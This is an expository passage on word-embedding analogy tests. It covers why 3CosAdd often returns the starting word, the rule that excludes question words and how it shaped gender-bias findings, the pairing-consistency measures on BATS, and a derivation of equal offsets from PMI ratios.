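When 3CosAdd fails, the information may still be in the vectors in a form that one subtraction can't retrieve. LRCos, a method from Drozd and colleagues, trains a classifier on words such as *sister*, *wife* and *woman*, then looks for a word that is near *king* and belongs to that class. Rogers and colleagues found that LRCos got far more BATS questions right than 3CosAdd, and that it did just as well when the question words were allowed as answers.

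Finley, Farmer and Pakhomov (2017), in *What Analogies Reveal about Word Vectors and their Compositionality*, found that 3CosAdd beats a similarity baseline on some relations. They pooled four test sets into 152,251 questions and scored each by reciprocal rank: 1 if the right word comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. The baseline ranks words by their similarity to b or to a\*, whichever puts the right answer higher. That choice requires knowing the answer, yet 3CosAdd still beat the baseline by 0.165 on average. The gain was 0.42 for named entities such as countries and their capitals, 0.35 for inflection, 0.11 for derivation and zero for most relations of word meaning. Male–female pairs were the main exception among the meaning relations, with a large gain. King and queen are therefore an unusually favorable example, though the offset does contribute something there.

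### Swapped vectors and flat pictures

Schluter's more basic objection is that nothing in the training should lead us to expect analogies at all. Training gives similar vectors to words in similar contexts, which could put *Dane*, *Frenchman* and *Spaniard* in one group and *Danish*, *French* and *Spanish* in another. Swapping the vectors of *Dane* and *Frenchman* leaves the average similarity within the group of people exactly the same, but the offset from *Danish* to *Dane* becomes the old offset from *Danish* to *Frenchman*, so the analogy no longer holds.

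This proves that a good score on word similarity doesn't guarantee correct analogies. Schluter's further conclusion, that training leaves analogies to chance, doesn't follow. Skip-gram fits a dot product for each word with each context, and *Dane* occurs near *Copenhagen* more often than *Frenchman* does. Swapping the vectors for *Dane* and *Frenchman* would make those dot products fit the data worse and raise the training loss. The co-occurrence statistics therefore determine which vector belongs to which word, though whether they also make the offsets parallel is a question for theory.

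Schluter also objects to normalising vectors before testing. GloVe vectors with 300 dimensions have an average length of about 5, and normalisation discards the differences in length that training produced. Without normalisation, accuracy on the Google questions fell from 46.2% to 20.6% at 50 dimensions, but only from 71.9% to 65.3% at 300. At 300 dimensions, the usual size, normalisation matters much less than excluding the question words from the possible answers.

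Plots of word pairs probably convinced more people than the scores did, so the objection to them is more damaging. Papers often show word pairs as parallel lines on a flat plot made with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. A two-dimensional plot keeps two of these directions and drops the other 298 or so. If one fits PCA to the whole vocabulary, the line between two related words may be almost perpendicular to the plot, and any parallels are due to chance. If one fits it only to, say, 20 countries and their capitals, the direction of greatest variation is likely to be the one that separates countries from capitals. Every line then runs from one cluster to the other, so the lines look roughly parallel. They would look much the same if someone joined France to Beijing and China to Paris, so the plot is evidence only that countries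 and capitals form two groups.

### Why the starting word wins

Linzen's 93% still needs an explanation. *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) splits the score into parts and shows that a and a\* do not cancel out to leave an offset near zero. Schluter had suggested that they are close enough together to do so, and Rogers and colleagues reason similarly.

Let p = a\* − a be the offset of the example pair and q = b\* − b the offset of the pair in question. The target is then b + p. To compare candidates, it is enough to take the dot product of each unit vector with the target, since the length of the target is the same for all of them. For the right answer, this gives

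(b + p)·b\* = b·b\* + p·b\*

Since b\* = b + q, the last term splits in two:

(b + p)·b\* = b·b\* + p·q + p·b

The term b·b\* is the similarity within a pair, such as *king* and *queen*. The term p·q measures how well the two offsets agree, which is what the test should measure. The term p·b doesn't involve b\*. Fournier and colleagues computed the averages for the 40 BATS relations with word2vec vectors. Within-pair similarity was large, and the agreement between offsets was always positive but almost always smaller than the within-pair similarity.

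The starting word b gets (b + p)·b = 1 + p·b. Subtracting this from the score of b\* shows that b\* beats b only if

p·q > 1 − b·b\*

The right side is the cosine distance between b and b\*. In the invented example with three-number vectors, *king* and *queen* have a cosine similarity of 0.79, so the distance is 0.21. The dot product of the offsets is 0.26, which is larger, so *queen* scores higher than *king*.

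The condition is easier to picture as an angle. For unit vectors, the squared length of q is 2(1 − b·b\*), so the condition becomes

cos(p, q) > |q| / (2|p|)

where the bars stand for length. If the two offsets are equally long, their cosine must be above 0.5, which means an angle of less than 60 degrees. With word2vec vectors, the average cosine between two offsets of the same relation is only about 0.3 for inflection, and lower for the other types in BATS. The invented example has a cosine of 0.85, which is one way in which it is too neat.

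More realistic values are a similarity of 0.70 between b and b\*, and offsets p and q of equal length with a cosine of 0.30, which give p·q = 0.18. Without the p·b term, which all candidates share, b\* scores 0.70 + 0.18 = 0.88 and b scores 1, so the starting word b wins. Suppose b is excluded, and the best remaining rival has a similarity of 0.60 to b and its offset from b is perpendicular to p. The rival then scores 0.60, and b\* wins. Even if p and q were perpendicular, b\* would win with 0.70, and the test would still count the answer as correct.

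At a similarity of 0.70, each offset in this example has a length of 0.77, compared with 1 for the word vectors. Only pairs with a similarity above about 0.95 have offsets shorter than a third of a word vector. Fournier and colleagues found that offsets in real embeddings are about as long as the word vectors. So 3CosAdd moves far from b, but mostly in a direction where there are no words, and b remains the nearest one.

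Fournier and colleagues then scored six sets of vectors on BATS with and without the rule, and the table below shows four of them. Numberbatch is an embedding that draws on both text and a hand-built network of facts. The BERT vectors are the ones that language model uses to represent a word before it processes the context. The first number in each cell is the percentage correct with the question words barred, and the second is the percentage with them allowed.

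| Vectors | Inflection | Derivation | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.6 / 9.9 | 15.8 / 0.5 | 19.8 / 20.3 | 6.3 / 0.6 |
| GloVe | 64.5 / 22.4 | 16.7 / 2.2 | 28.1 / 12.2 | 8.0 / 0.8 |
| Numberbatch | 36.0 / 22.6 | 6.0 / 2.9 | 5.6 / 6.6 | 0.4 / 0.6 |
| BERT | 56.8 / 1.8 | 28.8 / 22.9 | 4.1 / 7.3 | 0.2 / 1.5 |

On inflection, word2vec scores far higher than Numberbatch with the rule and far lower without it. Fournier and colleagues recommend dropping the test and comparing offsets directly, with the offsets of wrongly paired words as a baseline. By that measure, the embeddings do have regular offsets, most clearly for inflection. A cosine of 0.3 between offsets is low, but in 300 dimensions it is far above what unrelated directions would give.

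Levy and Goldberg had already pointed out that the similarity within a pair carries some useful information. If *France* and *Paris* differ mainly in that one is a country and the other a capital, they should be similar in everything else. A good analogy needs that similarity too, so it makes some sense for a score to include it, but one can't tell from the total how much came from the offset.

### Right answers that the rule forbids

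In the table's encyclopedic column, word2vec's score unexpectedly rose from 19.8% to 20.3% when the question words were allowed as answers. The scores of Numberbatch and BERT also rose.

Allowing the question words as answers adds three candidates to the search and changes nothing else. This can make a right answer wrong, but it can make a wrong answer right only if one of those three words is the right answer. So BATS must contain questions whose answer is one of their own words. Rogers and colleagues give the example snow : white :: sugar : ?. The answer is *white*, which is a\*, so the rule against question words makes it impossible to give. They find the problem in the encyclopedic relations between things and their colours, countries and their languages, and animals and their young or their shelters. They noticed it because 3CosAdd's accuracy dropped unexpectedly where a\* and b\* were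 most similar.

This explains how the score can rise, but not why GloVe's score on the same relations fell from 28.1% to 12.2%. Without the rule, word2vec presumably also misses many questions it had answered correctly, but gains about as many where the answer repeats a question word. Scoring the questions with a repeated answer separately would test this. Until someone does that, the 20.3% shouldn't count as evidence that word2vec has better offsets for facts than for grammar. It may mostly reflect how often the model returns a\* when a\* is right.

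The same problem arises when the answer is spelled the same as a word in the question. The past tense of *split* is *split*, and the capital of Singapore is Singapore. A word embedding has one vector for each spelling, so the correct answer is again a question word. The four words in each Google question are always different, so there the rule can only help.

### Programmer and homemaker

The rule had its most public consequences in research on bias. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that the word2vec vectors trained on Google News complete man : computer programmer :: woman : ? with *homemaker*, and father : doctor :: mother : ? with *nurse*. These examples spread widely as proof that embeddings absorb sexism from text.

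Nissim and colleagues reply that the method could not have given any other kind of answer. The unbiased way to complete man : doctor :: woman : ? is *doctor*, and 3CosAdd bars *doctor* because it is a question word. They reran the famous queries on the same vectors:

| Query | Question words barred | Question words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor :: woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor :: she : ? | nurse | doctor |
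| man : computer programmer :: woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

The reply is correct about the method, but the right-hand column doesn't show that the vectors are unbiased. With the question words allowed, 3CosAdd nearly always returns b. The same vectors complete man : king :: woman : ? with *king*, which doesn't show that they encode kingship as gender-neutral. So *nurse* is weak evidence of bias, and *doctor* is no stronger as evidence against it.

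Bolukbasi and colleagues explain in an appendix that their definition excludes b because b itself is often the word closest to the target. They add that the next closest word is often just very similar to b, in which case the analogy also works in reverse: she is to x as he is to y, and she is to y as he is to x. Running a query in both directions is therefore an easy way to check whether gender affected the answer. Nissim and colleagues observe that people who look for bias usually query only in the direction where they expect to find it.

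For their main count, Bolukbasi and colleagues instead started from only the pair *she* and *he* and searched the whole vocabulary for pairs x and y that lie within a distance of 1 of each other and whose difference x − y is most nearly parallel to *she* − *he*. Ten American crowd workers judged each of the top 150 pairs. At least half of them called 72 pairs appropriate, such as queen–king, and 29 pairs stereotyped, such as nurse–surgeon and sewing–carpentry. This is better evidence than the homemaker example because the order within each pair is informative, with *nurse* on the *she* side and *surgeon* on the *he* side. But the search still can't pair a word with itself, and it looks for the most gendered pairs, so it shows that stereotyped pairs exist and rank high but doesn't measure how gendered a typical word is.

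The results also depend on the settings. Bolukbasi and colleagues used only the 50,000 most frequent words, which excludes *gynecologist*, at rank 51,839. When Nissim and colleagues varied the vocabulary and the distance limit, the same procedure completed man : doctor :: woman : ? with *doctors*, *nurse*, *midwife*, *gynecologist* or *woman*. Researchers also choose which answers to report. In the first version of a paper on racial bias, Manzini and colleagues accidentally reversed their query but still found an answer further down the list that fitted their hypothesis. One word they reported in a later version ranked 7,172nd on average when Nissim and colleagues reran the query.

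### Evidence of bias without analogies

Nissim and colleagues accept that word embeddings contain human biases but dispute that analogies are a good way to show them. Comparing words directly with *he* and *she* gives better evidence and needs no rule about question words. Bolukbasi and colleagues projected occupations onto the direction from *he* to *she*, which amounts to comparing each occupation's similarity to the two words. *Homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist* were furthest toward *she*, and *maestro*, *skipper* and *protege* were furthest toward *he*. The order correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is, and at 0.81 with the order in GloVe vectors trained on other text.

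The effect is modest for most words. Across 327 occupations, the average absolute cosine with the gender direction was 0.08, compared with the roughly 0.05 expected for random directions in 300 dimensions.

Part of this association reflects who does which job. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reports a correlation of 0.57 between the gender association of 62 occupations and the proportions of men and women who work in them in the United Kingdom. Stereotypes also contribute, beyond the real proportions. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) reports that when people's stereotype ratings and the real proportions are both used to predict the association in the vectors, only the ratings remain significant.

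Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, provide the strongest evidence that the bias goes beyond a single direction. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words by projection onto the gender direction, excluding words like *mother* that are gendered by definition, and clustered them into two groups. The groups matched the gender labels with 99.9% accuracy, and still matched with 92.5% accuracy when they used vectors from which Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed the gender direction. A classifier trained on 1,000 such words predicted the original gender labels of 4,000 others with 98.3% accuracy before the removal and 88.9% after it. For example, *nurse* is no longer closer to *she* than to *he* after the removal, but it is still close to *receptionist* and *caregiver*.

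Some of this clustering may reflect topic, since the most extreme female words include *bra* and *breastfeeding* and the most extreme male words include *rookie* and *training camp*. Gonen and Goldberg still consider such groupings the real danger, and they call gendered analogies "party tricks". A program that sorts job applications could learn to prefer words from one cluster without using *he* or *she*.

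Measures that avoid analogies also have faults. The most common one, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), compares sets of words, for example whether male names are closer to career words and female names to family words. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) proves that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, and that a suitable choice of comparison words can make almost any word look gendered relative to another. With a corrected measure, skip-gram vectors were on average no more gendered than the text they were trained on, although training exaggerated the gender of words that were already gendered. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) proposes another correction, which evens out the spread of the vectors across directions before the test. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) reports that scores like WEAT's don't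 predict how biased the applications that use the vectors are.

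## Which relations have a consistent direction

The Google analogy test set is heavily weighted toward pairs of countries and their capitals. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced BATS to cover a wider range of relations evenly, with fifty word pairs for each of forty relations.

| Type | What links the two words | Examples |
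|---|---|---|
| Inflection | they are grammatical forms of one word | student : students, strong : stronger |
| Derivation | a prefix or suffix turns one into the other | life : lifeless, create : recreate |
| Encyclopedic | a fact about the world | Athens : Greece, fox : den |
| Lexicographic | a relation of meaning, such as synonymy, opposition, or part and whole | sofa : couch, car : engine |

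Combining each pair with the 49 others gives 2,450 questions per relation, or nearly 100,000 in all. Gladkova and colleagues also tried to fix some faults of the older set. For example, its pair *walk* : *walks* could be two verbs or two nouns, so for inflection and derivation they left out words that the dictionary database WordNet lists under more than one part of speech. They also accepted multiple answers where several are right, such as *mammal* and *canine* as categories for *dog*.

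GloVe vectors trained on 5 billion words answered 80.4% of the Google questions correctly, but only 28.5% of the BATS questions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report a drop from 75% to below 30%, but their 75% comes from the original GloVe paper, which used different training text. The drop is slightly larger when the same vectors are tested on both sets.

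Accuracy varies widely, even among relations of the same type. Gladkova and colleagues also tested vectors made by compressing a table of PMI values to 1,000 dimensions. With a window of four words, these vectors got 79% of the questions on countries and capitals right and 0% of those on animals and their shelters, although both relations are encyclopedic. They got 70% on regular plurals and 2% on pairs like *provide* : *provider*. Rare words may explain some of the low scores, but not the 2%, because the words in those pairs are about as frequent as those in the male–female relation, which reached 25%.

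### Two clusters without a relation

Even 79% accuracy on capitals doesn't establish a consistent capital-of direction. Vector arithmetic can also give right answers because the words in each pair are similar, or because countries and capitals form separate clusters. Offsets from one cluster to the other are roughly parallel even when countries are paired with the wrong capitals. Fournier and colleagues therefore proposed two measures, one of how parallel a relation's offsets are and one of whether pairing the words correctly makes them more parallel.

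Both start from the offset of each pair, scaled to length 1:

o_i = (a_i\* − a_i) / |a_i\* − a_i|

Offset concentration is the average cosine between the offsets of different pairs. For N pairs,

concentration = 1/(N(N − 1)) · Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} o_i·o_j

It is 1 if all the offsets are parallel and about 0 if they point in unrelated directions.

Pairing consistency compares the true pairs with shuffled ones. Keep the starting words, and deal out the end words again so that nobody gets the right partner. For fifty pairs, there are 1,225 cosines between true offsets and as many between shuffled offsets. Now draw one cosine from each set at random. The chance that the true one is higher, counting a tie as half, is a standard statistic called the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. Fournier and colleagues average it over fifty shuffles:

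consistency = 1/50 · Σ_s AUC(cosines of true offsets, cosines of shuffle s)

A value of 0.5 means that true pairs are no more parallel than wrong ones, and 1 means that they always are.

Two invented spaces with three-number vectors illustrate the difference:

| Space | France | China | Paris | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters only | (0, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | (3, 0, 1) | (3, 0, −1) |
| Clusters and pairing | (0, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) | (3, 1, 0) | (3, −1, 0) |

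In both spaces, the countries have 0 as their first number and the capitals have 3. Take the space with clusters only.

1. The true offsets are *Paris* − *France* = (3, −1, 1) and *Beijing* − *China* = (3, 1, −1). Their cosine is (9 − 1 − 1)/11 = 0.64.
2. The swapped offsets are *Beijing* − *France* = (3, −1, −1) and *Paris* − *China* = (3, 1, 1). Their cosine is also 0.64.

The concentration is high, at 0.64, but it reflects only the separation between countries as a group and capitals as a group. In this space, France is no more connected to Paris than to Beijing, and the consistency is 0.5.

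In the other space, both true offsets are (3, 0, 0), so their cosine is 1. The swapped offsets are (3, −2, 0) and (3, 2, 0), with a cosine of 5/13 = 0.38. The true offsets are more parallel than the swapped ones, and the consistency is 1. Adding the offset from *France* to *Paris* to *China* gives exactly *Beijing*.

### What word2vec encodes

Fournier and colleagues applied both measures to the word2vec vectors that Google released. They also measured the concentration of several kinds of wrong pairs:

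| Measure and pairs | Inflection | Derivation | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, true pairs | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |
| Concentration, true pairs | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| Concentration, same words shuffled | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.015 |
| Concentration, end words from another relation of the type | 0.147 | 0.120 | 0.260 | 0.093 |
| Concentration, random starting words | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.204 | 0.069 |

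Every kind of wrong pair had a consistency of 0.5, as it should.

Most of the parallelism in the encyclopedic relations comes from where the groups of words lie, and little of it from facts such as which capital belongs to which country. The concentration for these relations is 0.198, and shuffling the partners lowers it only to 0.170. Taking the end words from a different encyclopedic relation, as if pairing countries with animal sounds, raises it to 0.260. Fournier and colleagues suggest that mismatched categories may lie further apart than matched ones. This would make the angles between the offsets smaller, just as lines from one town to another are closer to parallel when the towns are further apart. Random starting words also give a slightly higher concentration than the real pairs, 0.204.

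For inflection, by contrast, shuffling the partners cuts the concentration from 0.295 to 0.111, and a cosine from the true pairs is higher than one from the shuffled pairs about 85% of the time. The rate is 68% for derivation, 56% for encyclopedic relations and 54% for lexicographic ones. Each rate is an average over ten relations, so the encyclopedic figure could reflect a clear direction in one or two relations and none in the rest.

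Consistency was also higher where the two words of a pair were more similar, and a little algebra explains why. Multiplying out the dot products shows that (*Paris* − *France*)·(*Beijing* − *China*) exceeds (*Beijing* − *France*)·(*Paris* − *China*) by exactly

(France·Paris + China·Beijing) − (France·Beijing + China·Paris)

The true offsets agree better than the swapped ones when countries are, on the whole, more similar to their own capital than to the other capital. This condition is only approximate for pairing consistency, which uses cosines and so also depends on the lengths of the offsets. But pairing consistency still depends on within-pair similarity. It removes only the similarity that a country has to all capitals alike.

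### GloVe, Numberbatch, BERT and GPT-2

The ranking of embeddings depends on the measure, and the table shows pairing consistency. For GPT-2, another language model, Fournier and colleagues used the same kind of context-free vectors as for BERT.

| Vectors | Inflection | Derivation | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.851 | 0.679 | 0.559 | 0.539 |
| GloVe | 0.860 | 0.710 | 0.623 | 0.550 |
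| Numberbatch | 0.924 | 0.805 | 0.674 | 0.552 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.632 | 0.569 | 0.517 |
| GPT-2 | 0.651 | 0.732 | 0.513 | 0.508 |

Numberbatch has the most consistent offsets for all four relation types, yet word2vec scored far higher on inflection in the standard analogy test. Higher analogy accuracy therefore does not guarantee more consistent offsets. GPT-2 is the only one of the five whose offsets are more consistent for derivation than for inflection.

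None of the five gets far above chance on lexicographic relations. The results don't depend on one particular set of vectors. In *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines*, Ri, Lee and Verma (2023) trained skip-gram and GloVe on a 2023 copy of Wikipedia and found an average consistency over BATS of 0.675 for skip-gram and 0.667 for GloVe. The four types in the table average 0.657 for word2vec and 0.686 for GloVe.

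### Why relations of meaning do worse

Symmetric relations could hardly have a constant offset. If *sofa* : *couch* is a pair of synonyms, so is *couch* : *sofa*, and the two offsets point in opposite directions. The same is true of opposites such as *up* : *down*. Unless the people who compile the pairs happen to order the words consistently, the offsets should cancel out.

Other ordered relations are mixed with something else. *Insights into Analogy Completion from the Biomedical Domain* (Newman-Griffis, Lai and Fosler-Lussier, 2017) gives the example brother : sister :: husband : wife. Both pairs go from a male word to its female counterpart, but a brother and sister are also siblings, and a husband and wife are married. The offsets can match only if gender outweighs these other relations. A relation can also be too vague to pick out one answer. In apricot : stone :: trumpet : ?, the stone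 is part of the apricot, but a trumpet has several parts, including the mouthpiece, valves and slide. Ri and colleagues make a similar complaint about colours in BATS, which pairs *sun* with *orange* although *red* would fit equally well.

Vagueness is only part of the explanation. Newman-Griffis and colleagues built a medical test set of 25 relations, such as a gene and the protein it encodes, and dropped any relation they judged too loose. Accuracy was still under 10% on most of them, even when they accepted any of several right answers.

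### Relations that the offset misses

In *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) developed LRCos to find relations that 3CosAdd misses. To complete *mad* : ?, LRCos learns from many pairs such as *happy* : *happiness*, without using an offset.

1. Collect the end words of the example pairs, such as *happiness*, as positive examples. Use the starting words and some random words as negative ones.
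2. Train a logistic regression on them. This is a classifier that adds up the numbers in a word's vector, each multiplied by a learned weight, and turns the total into a probability. Here it estimates the probability that a word belongs to the class of the end words.
3. Score every candidate x by P(x is in the class) · cos(x, *mad*) and return the highest.

In each round they held out two of a relation's fifty pairs as questions and learned from the other 48. Since 3CosAdd sees only one example pair, they added a fairer comparison, 3CosAvg, which adds the average offset of the same 48 pairs. With skip-gram vectors, the percentages of correct answers on BATS were:

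| Method | Inflection | Derivation | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3CosAdd | 61.0 | 11.2 | 26.5 | 9.1 |
| 3CosAvg | 69.8 | 15.2 | 34.6 | 9.6 |
| LRCos | 87.2 | 45.6 | 43.6 | 15.4 |

On derivational relations, averaging 48 offsets raises accuracy by four points over 3CosAdd, and LRCos raises it by 34. So the vectors contain far more information about prefixes and suffixes than 3CosAdd can extract. LRCos also helped in Russian, where nouns have many case endings. On six relations between noun forms, it raised the accuracy of compressed count vectors from 18.0% to 43.1%.

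Drozd and colleagues question the assumption that relations between words must be linear relations between vectors. But their method doesn't support the conclusion that the missing relations are present in some non-linear form. It uses logistic regression, which is linear and separates classes with a flat boundary, and the classifiers they tried with curved boundaries were no more accurate. Many relations instead lack a constant offset. For example, words ending in *-ness* can lie together on one side of a flat boundary, with *madness* the closest of them to *mad*, while the step from *mad* to *madness* differs from the step from *happy* to *happiness*. A classifier trained directly on the offsets was "not successful", which fits this reading.

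LRCos relies on class membership and similarity within pairs, which can also produce right answers in 3CosAdd without any common direction. Its high scores are therefore good evidence that the embeddings contain the information, but no evidence of a relation vector. The method's classifier has little to learn from synonym pairs, because their end words, such as *automobile* and *faithful*, don't form a class.

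3CosAdd tends to return the wrong form of the correct verb, while LRCos sometimes returns a different verb in the correct form. For example, LRCos completes ask : asks :: happen : ? with *realizes*. In many of the errors, the wrong answer scores only slightly higher than the correct one. For Johnny Depp's occupation, *screenwriter* scored 0.36 and the correct answer, *actor*, scored 0.35.

### Newer embedding models

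Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, repeated these tests on BATS with thirteen models. Each cell below shows the percentage correct with 3CosAdd, then with LRCos. Neither method was allowed to answer with a word from the question. SBERT is a small model for comparing sentences, ada-002 is an OpenAI embedding model, and Llama 3 is Meta's language model, here with 8 billion parameters.

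| Model | Inflection | Derivation | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 77.5 / 93.2 | 31.9 / 60.0 | 13.7 / 22.4 | 6.2 / 8.6 |
| GloVe | 72.0 / 88.0 | 35.1 / 54.4 | 26.2 / 44.0 | 6.0 / 8.6 |
| SBERT | 46.1 / 80.8 | 39.3 / 64.2 | 4.6 / 27.0 | 7.3 / 22.8 |
| ada-002 | 76.1 / 60.6 | 67.7 / 48.2 | 11.5 / 28.0 | 9.7 / 13.2 |
| Llama 3 | 7.9 / 4.4 | 9.9 / 5.8 | 1.1 / 10.4 | 0.9 / 0.6 |

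These models chose from at most about 80,000 dictionary words, whereas Gladkova and colleagues used a vocabulary of 301,949, so the scores aren't comparable with the older ones. The main change in the table is in derivation, where ada-002 gets twice as many questions right as word2vec with plain vector addition (3CosAdd). With the same method, ada-002 does worse than GloVe on encyclopedic relations, and all five models shown get less than a tenth of the lexicographic questions right. Mahajan and colleagues still tested analogy accuracy, which is a flawed measure, and did not measure pairing consistency.

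Llama 3 probably scored low because the vectors for its single-word inputs came from the final layer, which serves to predict the next word. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, found regular offsets in part of the internal vectors of an earlier model, Llama-2-7b. They transformed the vectors using the weights of the model's concept induction heads, which are components that copy the meanings of words from one place in a text to another. Accuracy on analogies like Athens − Greece + China = Beijing was 80% with the transformed vectors, against 47% with the untransformed ones. A relation can thus have a consistent direction in a subspace even when other information in the full vectors hides it.

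The ranking of relation types can reverse inside a language model. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) adapted BATS to prompts for GPT-J, an open language model. They tried to predict the model's answer by multiplying its middle-layer vector for the question word by a matrix (a table of weights). The prediction matched the model's own next token 90% of the time for inflection and derivation, but only 40% for the other relations. When they added one average offset to the vector instead of multiplying it by a matrix, the method failed on inflection and derivation but worked well on many encyclopedic and lexicographic relations. Static word vectors show the opposite pattern, but the comparison isn't direct, because Xia and Kalita's offsets lead from a word in the middle of the network to a prediction at its end, while word2vec's lead from one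 word to another.

A matrix is much more flexible than an offset, so it is easier to find one that fits. In *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026) extended BATS to at least 100 pairs per relation and tested GloVe and two newer models, RoBERTa and ModernBERT. For each relation, they joined the two vectors of each pair end to end and looked for a matrix that maps every related pair to zero and every unrelated pair to a vector of length at least 1. The error, which measures how far from zero the related pairs remain, was 0 for inflection and derivation in all three models, 0.45 to 0.47 for encyclopedic relations, and 0.81 to 0.92 for lexicographic relations.

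Most of this ranking of relation types may follow from the method, though it looks the same as the ranking that pairing consistency gives. Each word has at least 300 numbers and each grammatical relation has only about 100 to 200 pairs, so a matrix with zero error exists for almost any one-to-one list of pairs, including a shuffled one. Relations with several answers per word force an error whatever the embedding. Suppose that *banana* : *yellow*, *banana* : *green* and *grass* : *green* count as related and *grass* : *yellow* does not. The joined vector for *grass* : *yellow* equals that for *banana* : *yellow*, minus that for *banana* : *green*, plus that for *grass* : *green*, so a matrix that sends the three related pairs to zero must send *grass* : *yellow* to zero too. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues report no test on pairs left out of the fit or on shuffled pairs, either of which would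 help show how much of the ranking comes from the embeddings rather than the method.

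## Deriving offsets from ratios of word probabilities

Skip-gram's training never compares one pair of words with another, so it isn't obvious why related pairs should have parallel offsets. The classic explanation starts from ratios of probabilities. Pennington, Socher and Manning, who designed GloVe, used a large corpus to estimate p(x|ice), the probability that a word near *ice* is x, and divided it by p(x|steam). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) reproduces their results. The ratio is 8.9 for *solid* and 0.085 for *gas*. It is close to 1 for *water* (1.36), which goes with both words, and for *fashion* (0.96), which goes with neither. Ratios far from 1 therefore identify words that distinguish ice from steam.

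If *king* differs from *queen* in the way that *man* differs from *woman*, the same context words should separate both pairs, and to the same degree:

p(x|king) / p(x|queen) ≈ p(x|man) / p(x|woman), for every word x

Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) explain in *RAND-WALK* why this ratio condition is plausible. Both sides should be near 1 for neutral words such as *walks* and *food*, above 1 for *he* and *Henry*, and below 1 for *she* and *Elizabeth*.

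### From equal ratios to equal offsets

The derivation also uses the result that skip-gram, at its optimum, would give w·c = PMI(w,c) − log k. Levy and Goldberg describe this as implicitly factorising a matrix of shifted PMI values, with a row for each word and a column for each context. Factorising the matrix means finding vectors whose dot products reproduce its entries. Below, *king* stands for the word's vector and c(x) for the context vector of x.

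1. Take logarithms of the ratio condition, treating it as exact. Then log p(x|king) − log p(x|queen) = log p(x|man) − log p(x|woman).
2. PMI(x, king) is log p(x|king) − log p(x), and likewise for the other three words. The term log p(x) cancels on each side, so PMI(x, king) − PMI(x, queen) = PMI(x, man) − PMI(x, woman).
3. Replace each PMI with a dot product plus log k. The log k terms cancel too, which leaves (*king* − *queen*)·c(x) = (*man* − *woman*)·c(x).
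4. Let d be the difference between the two offsets, (*king* − *queen*) − (*man* − *woman*). Then d·c(x) = 0 for every x, so d is perpendicular to every context vector.
5. If the context vectors span the space, every vector is a weighted sum of them, including d. Then d·d = 0, and only the zero vector has length zero.

So *king* − *queen* = *man* − *woman*, and the offsets are equal in both length and direction. Conversely, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018) prove in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* that if the dot products match PMI exactly, equal offsets imply equal ratios for every word in the vocabulary.

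Suppose three context words have these invented probabilities:

| Context word | Near *man* | Near *woman* | Near *king* | Near *queen* | Ratio in both pairs | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 4% | 1% | 2% | 0.5% | 4 | 1.39 |
| she | 1% | 4% | 0.5% | 2% | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| throne | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1 | 0 |

The offsets depend only on the ratios within each pair, so it doesn't matter that *throne* is 80 times as likely near *king* as near *man*. Let the context vectors be (1, 0) for *he*, (−1, 0) for *she* and (0, 1) for *throne*. The offset *man* − *woman* must have dot products of 1.39, −1.39 and 0 with these vectors, so it is (1.39, 0). The offset *king* − *queen* must have the same dot products, so it is also (1.39, 0).

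Without *throne*, the context vectors would all lie on one line, so *king* − *queen* could be (1.39, 5) and still fit the ratios. If *throne* were half as likely near *queen* as near *king*, the offset would be (1.39, 0.69), which has a cosine of 0.89 with the other offset.

Any term that depends only on the context cancels in the subtraction. This includes the effect of word2vec's adjusted frequencies for drawing negative samples, which shift the dot product with a given context by the same amount for all four words. GloVe's word bias terms cancel only if they follow the logarithms of the words' frequencies, and training does not ensure this. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, suspect that this freedom makes the effect weaker in GloVe. Fournier and colleagues' measurements of pairing consistency show no sign of this, since GloVe scored slightly above word2vec on all four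 types of relation, but the two sets of vectors were trained on different texts.

### How well the ratios match

Ethayarajh and colleagues note that the ratio condition began as a conjecture, without a derivation or supporting data. Most later theories assume it holds. Korchinski and colleagues ask how good an approximation it is, but the answer is hard to find.

The ratio condition can't hold exactly for every word. *Queen* appears near *bee* far more often than *king* does, and there is no reason for *woman* and *man* to differ in the same way. Words with several meanings often cause this problem, because a word's probabilities mix all its senses. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the example open : closed :: high : low, which makes sense to a reader but is unlikely to hold between vectors. Arora and colleagues therefore include an error factor for each pair and each context word, which can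 be large.

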